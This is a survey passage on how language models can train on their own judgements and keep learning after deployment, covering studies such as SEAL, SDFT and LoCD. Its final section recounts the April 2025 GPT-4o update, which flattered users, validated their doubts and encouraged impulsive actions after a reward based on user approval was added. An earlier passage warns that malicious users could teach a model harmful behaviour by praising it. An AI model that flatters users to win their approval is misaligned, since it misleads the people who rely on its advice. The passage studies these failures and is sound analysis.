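In the June 2026 study of logic puzzles mentioned earlier, Qi and colleagues supplied the questions and left everything else to the model. This design isolates how much worse training works when the model's own judgement replaces correct answers. The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. Training then favoured solutions it had mostly judged correct over ones it had mostly judged wrong. For comparison, the team trained the same model with verdicts based on the true answers.

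| Training of Gemma 3 4B | Accuracy on all puzzles (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0 |
| Own verdicts, one round | 40.7 |
| Own verdicts, with solutions revised after criticism | 42.2 |
| Own verdicts, three rounds | 44.1 |
| Own verdicts, easy puzzles and then harder ones | 44.8 |
| True answers, one round | 46.6 |
| True answers, easy puzzles and then harder ones | 53.3 |

Qi and colleagues compared every method with the 53.3% and reported a gap of 8 to 13 points. When both methods used the same schedule, the gap was about 6 points after one round and 8.5 points with the two-stage schedule. The gap depends heavily on the model. With revision, the 12B version of Gemma came within a point of its result with true answers, but Qwen2.5-7B rose only from 17.3% to 19.4%, while it reached 30.6% with true answers.

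The 4B model was a poor judge at first. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, it accepted 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones. After one round of training, it accepted 31 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones. Judging many times and discarding doubtful cases was enough to start the improvement, and the better judge could then help in the next round.

The team also tried a mixed collection of questions, including proofs and science questions that no program could mark. The 4B model's scores on four mathematics tests rose by at most 2.9 points, and one fell slightly. There were no true answers to train on for comparison, so the study doesn't show how much of this weak result was due to poor judgement.

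Self-training may work better as preparation for labels than as a replacement. Qi and colleagues trained the model for one round on its own verdicts and then one round on true answers, after which it scored 53.2% on the logic puzzles. They did not test two rounds of true answers on the same easy puzzles. Huang and colleagues found that models improved more from labelled data if they had first trained with R-Zero.

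### New knowledge, better use or answer format

A higher score can mean that a model has learned something new, that it more reliably retrieves what it had already learned, or that it puts its answers in a form the test accepts. Different controls can separate these explanations.

Of the possible explanations for Sick and colleagues' gains, better answer formatting is the easiest to rule out. They scored multiple-choice questions by the probability the model gave each option, so the model didn't have to write anything. When the model reasoned before answering, every answer was readable both before and after training.

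Some of R-Zero's gains on general tests might come from learning how to answer rather than from new knowledge. OctoThinker-8B solved 87% of the GSM8K problems before training but scored only 20% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, where guessing gives about 10%. Training on mathematics questions from an untrained proposer raised that score to 41%, and full R-Zero training did no better. The model is unlikely to have learned so much law and biology from mathematics questions, so it probably learned to answer in the expected way. For Qwen3-4B, the project page gives a starting MMLU-Pro score of 37%, whereas the later conference paper gives 51%, which reduces the apparent gain from 14 points to 5. The way researchers test the untrained model can therefore affect the reported gain more than the training does.

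Training with random rewards would be another useful control, because Qwen-Math models can improve even with those. This control would be especially informative for R-Zero and Absolute Zero, which both gained most on Qwen models and less on Llama models. Sick and colleagues' test with the solution to a different question served a similar purpose.

Researchers can test whether training adds new abilities or only makes better use of old ones by comparing single-attempt accuracy with the share of problems the model solves at least once in many attempts. If training only makes the model more likely to produce correct answers it could already reach, single-attempt accuracy will rise but the share solved at least once will stay the same. Qi and colleagues ran this test with 32 attempts. After three rounds on the logic puzzles, single-attempt accuracy had risen from 31.0% to 44.1%, and the share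 solved at least once had risen from 78.0% to 78.8%. On MATH-500, single-attempt accuracy rose from 75.8% to 78.3%, and the share solved at least once rose from 93.8% to 94.0%.

This is good evidence of sharpening, but the test could hardly detect anything else. A puzzle with three people has only eight possible answers, so 32 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. On MATH-500, the model could already solve nearly everything in 32 attempts. Problems that the original model never solves would make a better test.

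The results of On-Policy Self-Training also suggest that training helps the model use knowledge it already has. Letting the original Gemma model reason before answering raised its MMLU score from 37.5% to 69.9%, about three times the gain from training it to answer without reasoning. The original model could already work out many of the answers that training taught it to give directly. Sick and colleagues say that the method can only amplify what a model knows.

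A model could still reach new conclusions by reasoning from old facts, as mathematicians do, but writing its own questions can't supply facts that are missing from its training. Researchers could test whether a model has gained new facts by asking it about invented diseases or recent events that the original model has no way to answer. Absolute Zero can provide new information, though only about what programs do, because running a program can produce a result that the model did not predict.

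## Learning after deployment, when no labels arrive

A deployed model constantly receives information that it could not have worked out for itself. People give it documents written after its training ended, ask for tasks it has never practised and react to its answers. Most models can use this information during a conversation but retain none of it afterwards. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep old memories but can't form new ones. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often leave a deployed model's weights unchanged for months.

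### What changes when training never stops

Continual learning means updating a model repeatedly as new tasks and information arrive, without losing what it could do before. In ordinary training, developers set some examples aside and test the finished model on them. Behrouz and colleagues point out that a continual learner has no separate training and testing phases. Its tasks keep changing, and it may see each one only once. Suppose a hospital's model reads the first report of a new drug's side effect on Monday and trains on it overnight. On Tuesday, nobody has test questions about that side effect, and the next report may concern another drug. Older tests can show whether the model has lost a skill, but not whether it learned correctly from Monday's report.

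Losing old skills while training on new ones is called catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen even when the network has the capacity for both. For example, suppose a model has two weights, $w_1 = w_2 = 1$. It does an old task correctly when $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ and a new one correctly when $w_1 = 2$, so $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 0$ would work for both. But training on the new task alone raises $w_1$ to 2 and leaves $w_2$ at 1, so the sum becomes 3 and the model fails the old task.

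Retraining on all the old and new data together avoids this, but takes too much compute to do often. Rehearsal takes less, because it only mixes some old examples into each update. Behrouz and colleagues propose alternating periods of use with periods of "sleep", in which the model transfers recent knowledge into newly activated weights and then trains on examples it generates. These methods help a model keep what it has learned, but whether it learns the right things depends on the training signal. After deployment, that signal can come from new text, from demonstrations and the results of the model's own actions, or from users' reactions.

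### Silver and Sutton's case for learning from consequences

The best-known argument for training on such signals is from Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that human data is running out as a source of improvement, and that any fixed method of generating synthetic data will also fall behind as models improve. An agent's own experience doesn't have this limit, because a stronger agent encounters new situations and learns from them. Their example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

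Silver and Sutton criticize human feedback mainly because people usually judge an action before seeing what it leads to. An expert who rates a cake recipe is predicting how the cake will taste. If the expert underrates an unusual recipe, a model trained on the ratings will learn to avoid it. They call this "human prejudgement" and propose replacing it with grounded rewards, which measure what happened after the action. People can still supply these rewards, for example by reporting whether the cake was tasty or whether a headache went away. Other grounded rewards include exam results, heart rate and the measured strength of a new material.

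For the new drug, a grounded reward would compare the model's prediction with what happened to patients, so it would still take years to arrive. Blood tests after a week would give a faster reward but would miss any harm that takes longer to appear.

Someone also has to decide which consequences count. Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to combine measurements into a reward according to the user's goal. The network would adjust the combination when the user reports being satisfied or dissatisfied. If the goal is to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. They hope a small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of independent learning.

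The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that they don't explain how the network would choose among measurements, or which should count more when two conflict. Suppose a fitness assistant earns 1 point for every 1,000 extra steps and 2 points for every extra hour of sleep. Advice that makes someone walk 5,000 more steps and sleep two hours less earns 5 − 4 = 1 point, so training reinforces it. The measurements are accurate but weighted wrongly. The user could correct the weights by complaining, but many people would notice the extra steps before the effects of poor sleep.

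Another reply has its conclusion in its title, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. In the discussion, a reader asks what happens if the agent's circumstances change faster than people can edit the reward. Elsewhere in the discussion, the post's author argues that unfamiliar situations are less of a problem for an agent that keeps learning, because it gets feedback on each new thing it tries. The author makes an exception for actions that can't be undone, such as recommending a dangerous drug, because the feedback comes too late for the patient.

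Silver and Sutton are right that the consequences of a model's actions can reveal what a human rater would have missed. But people still have to choose what to measure for a reward grounded in those consequences, and the essay proposes the approach without experiments.

### New text: a model that writes its own study notes

The simplest way to teach a model new facts is to continue next-token training on a document that contains them, but training on a single short passage helps surprisingly little. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, using Qwen2.5-7B and passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. When the model answered questions about a passage without seeing it, training on that passage had raised its accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5%.

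Students often learn more from rewriting a text as notes than from rereading it. The team at MIT therefore trained the model to write useful notes, with a method called SEAL:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit.
2. A copy of the model trains on the passage and the self-edit, changing only a small set of added weights.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy becomes the self-edit's reward.
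4. The model writes five self-edits for each passage, and the team trains it to produce more like the best one.

If the five copies answer 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 questions correctly, the model trains on the self-edit that led to four correct answers. The team ran two rounds with 50 passages each, then tested the model on new passages.

| Accuracy without seeing the passage (%) | Trained on one passage | Trained on 200 passages together |
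|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and self-edits, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

With one passage, reinforcement learning raised the score by 7.3 points over the notes the model wrote before that training, slightly beating notes from the much larger GPT-4.1. With 200 passages, which is closer to how a deployed model would have to learn, it added only 2.8 points, or about 27 of the 974 test questions. Most of the gain with 200 passages came from having the model write notes, even without reinforcement learning.

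SEAL needs labels to learn how to write its notes, though it can then learn from a new passage without them. The reward in step 3 comes from SQuAD's questions and reference answers. The two rounds used a few hundred labelled questions, at about five per passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these questions itself while it can still see the passage. On-Policy Self-Training has since shown that a model can learn from its own questions, though without new documents. The reward is also slow to compute, because training and testing a copy of the model takes 30 to 45 seconds for every self-edit.

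The team also tested SEAL on a stream of passages, updating the same model after each one. Accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined but never collapsed completely. SEAL has no mechanism to prevent forgetting, so the result is a baseline. The researchers could measure the decline because they had reference questions for every passage, but a deployed model would have none for the documents it had just read. SEAL also doesn't check whether a document is true, so if Monday's report is wrong about which drug was to blame, good notes will help the model remember the error.

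### Demonstrations: the same model as teacher and student

People sometimes can't write a reward for a task but can show how to do it. Ordinary fine-tuning on such demonstrations teaches the model to reproduce someone else's wording, and can damage other skills. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use a gentler method in which the model acts as its own teacher, as in On-Policy Self-Training, but with a demonstration in the teacher's prompt. In tests on calling software tools, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right call 42% of the time without a demonstration and 100% of the time with one.

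Their method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $c$ is the demonstration, $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)$ is the teacher. The team got the best results by swapping the two distributions in the formula.

Shenfeld and colleagues show that this objective amounts to reinforcement learning with the reward

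$$r(y, x, c) = \log \pi(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi_k(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the current student. Suppose the student gives the right tool call a probability of 0.1 and a wrong one 0.5, while the teacher gives them 0.6 and 0.1. The right call earns log 6 ≈ 1.8 and the wrong one earns log 0.2 ≈ −1.6. The model computes both numbers, but the difference between them comes from the demonstration, which is a label in the ordinary sense. SDFT makes better use of labels and does not remove the need for them.

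The main test of continual learning was to train one model on chemistry questions, then tool use, then medical reasoning. With SDFT, the model improved on each task and kept its earlier gains, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning its performance on each task fell once training moved to the next. One likely reason is that the teacher stays close to the original model. On tool use, the teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

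SDFT also taught the model facts from after its training data ended. The team generated questions and answers from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025. The model gave fully correct answers 9% of the time after next-token training on the articles, 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on the questions and 89% after SDFT. A model with the right article in its prompt scored 91%. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, SDFT scored 98% and ordinary fine-tuning 80%. Sharpening can't explain the gains, because the original model scored zero on all of these questions.

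The method works only if the model can learn from a demonstration in its prompt. With a 3-billion-parameter model, SDFT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the chemistry questions, but it did 4 points better with 7 billion parameters and 7 points better with 14 billion. The team has not tested SDFT on noisy demonstrations, and a teacher that follows a wrong demonstration will pass on the error. The model also still forgets some of what it learned before, and three tasks are too few to show whether this forgetting would build up over hundreds.

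### When a teacher that knows the answer does harm

Reasoning models write long solutions in which they try an approach, find a problem and go back. A teacher that is given the solution has little need to do this. Kaur and colleagues trained five reasoning models on about 15,000 mathematics problems, with a full reference solution in the teacher's prompt. All five then did worse on three mathematics competitions. Qwen3-1.7B's average score fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative drop of 17%, while OLMo-7B-Think's fell only from 61.2% to 60.4%.

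The added solution seems to be responsible, because the same student improved to 39.2% with a larger teacher that wasn't given the solution, but fell to 35.0% when the larger teacher was given it. In one response that eventually reached the right answer, the student began a correction with "but". The informed teacher assigned that word a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did, so training would discourage it. The student trained by the larger, informed teacher used "wait" 2.5 times per 1,000 tokens, down from 3.9. Kaur and colleagues note that they have not shown that using these words less caused the lower scores.

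A developer could easily miss this damage. When the team limited responses to between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the original models or better. The losses appeared at limits of 32,000 tokens and above, where the original models gained most from thinking longer.

Shenfeld and colleagues had found the opposite with a similar OLMo model, whose accuracy on medical questions rose from 31.2% to 43.7% with SDFT. Their demonstrations contained answers without reasoning. This fits Kaur and colleagues' finding that a teacher that saw only the final answer did less harm than one that saw the full solution. Kaur and colleagues add that the coding company Cursor trains its Composer 2.5 model with short hints in the teacher's prompt. The two teams also used different subjects, and Kaur and colleagues did not test continual learning, so it isn't clear how much harm a long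 series of such updates would do.

### Learning from failed attempts

After deployment, the model's own failures are often easier to collect than demonstrations. In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the model read a record of what it did and what happened, then write a short hint for the teacher's prompt. They first found that methods like SDFT, which train only on what the student writes, taught the student very little on problems it had failed in all 128 attempts, even though the teacher solved many more of them.

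The teacher can correct only the next token after whatever the student has written. If the right answer is "liver damage" and the student always begins with "headache", the teacher can make "liver" more likely, but it can't usefully teach the next word until the student starts writing "liver". In an experiment with invented facts, 32-token answers therefore took much longer to learn than four-token answers. Training on complete responses written by the teacher avoided this delay, but, as in ordinary fine-tuning, the student never practises continuing from its own mistakes.

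Localized Context Distillation (LoCD) combines the two. The model finds the part of its attempt that went wrong, the teacher rewrites only that part, and the student trains on the replacement. LoCD raised Qwen3-8B's success rate in a simulated online shop from 18.0% to 52.4%, while the best alternative reached 46.8%. On simulated household tasks, the success rate rose from 22.9% to 33.1%, while the best alternative reached 25.6%. The average score on eight mathematics tests rose from 31.8% to 48.0%.

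In the mathematics experiments, people supplied the model with reference solutions. In the shop and household experiments, the model received the results of its actions and no demonstrations, which is closer to what Silver and Sutton describe, but people had still built the simulators and defined success in them. A deployed agent would have to recognise its failures from signals such as an error message or a returned order, and some failures would produce no such signal. LoCD repeatedly collects new attempts and updates the model, but the experiments cover only one kind of task at a time. Its smaller changes to the weights might reduce forgetting, but testing this would require training on a sequence of different tasks.

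*Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (2026) uses no outside feedback. The model practises with an internal reward and stores the result as a soft prompt, a set of learned numbers placed before the input, while its weights stay frozen. Each memory is about 0.001% of the model's size, or roughly 70,000 numbers for a model with 7 billion parameters. Freezing the weights protects old skills, and a developer can delete a bad memory without retraining. But some memories made the model worse on other problems, and the paper calls handling them essential. Such memories are hard to identify without labels because an internal reward can be high for a wrong answer, as it was when models collapsed during majority-vote training.

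### Learning from what users say next

Users often reveal whether an answer helped without rating it. They say "great", rephrase the request or give up. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could learn from such reactions alone. The paper argues that recognising a complaint is easier than doing the task, so even a model that usually fails can detect that it has failed.

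The task was a game with ten abstract shapes. A person described three to five of them over several turns, and the model had to select exactly those shapes within 20 turns. There are 582 possible selections, and the shapes are hard to describe because one person may see a bat where another sees the letter "w". The team first fine-tuned IDEFICS2-8B, a small model that accepts images, on 25 games between people. After each round of games between people and the model, the original version of IDEFICS2 used the person's later messages to classify whether they had reacted positively to each of the model's actions. The best of six training methods fine-tuned the model only on the actions with positive reactions.

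Over six rounds, the share of games completed successfully rose from 31% to 82%. The team brought back the initial version of the model in the last round, and it completed 33% of its games, so most of the gain can't be explained by people getting better at describing shapes to the model. Pairs of people completed every game. The study covered 7,230 games with 55,004 messages and cost $11,180, mostly to pay players. A company with real users would not have to pay for their reactions.

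The reactions were a good signal because the players knew the right answer and could see what the model had selected. Fewer than 10% of the reactions that the original IDEFICS2 judged to be positive were actually negative. Users are in a similar position when they ask for a picture or a change to a website, but not when they ask for a summary of a long report or the side effects of a drug.

Six rounds is a longer test than most methods in this area have had, and progress stalled in the fourth and fifth rounds before resuming. The best method retrained the model from its original weights each round, using all the data so far, which avoids forgetting but takes more compute as data accumulates. Another method, which continued training the previous round's model, began to produce meaningless commands such as "Deselect select". Chen and colleagues could see these problems because every game had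 known targets. They expect that the model lost some of its abilities outside the game, and warn that malicious users could teach a deployed model harmful behaviour by praising it.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI had already been using reactions from far more people. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

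The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In an early assessment, the company said it believed that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that the model's memory of past conversations could also make the problem worse in some cases.

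Changing the weight of a reward can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.76 to 0.66. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70. Training then makes flattery more common, even though neither answer's score on the main reward has changed.

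Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well, and later called this "the wrong call". The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of approval as the new reward, so any approval gained through flattery would look like an improvement.

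Users usually click thumbs-up before they have acted on the advice, so the click is closer to the prejudgement that Silver and Sutton criticise than to the grounded feedback they recommend, even though it comes from the person the model is supposed to help. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should be a better measure of whether advice helped, but it takes longer to collect and depends on many things besides the model's answers. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

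The incident shows that companies already train deployed models on what users do, though in separate releases. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Releasing them separately gave it time to test each version and kept an earlier one available to restore. It finished releasing the April update on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. If a model updated its weights after every conversation, a gradual drift towards flattery would be harder to spot, and restoring an earlier version would erase everything useful the model had learned since.
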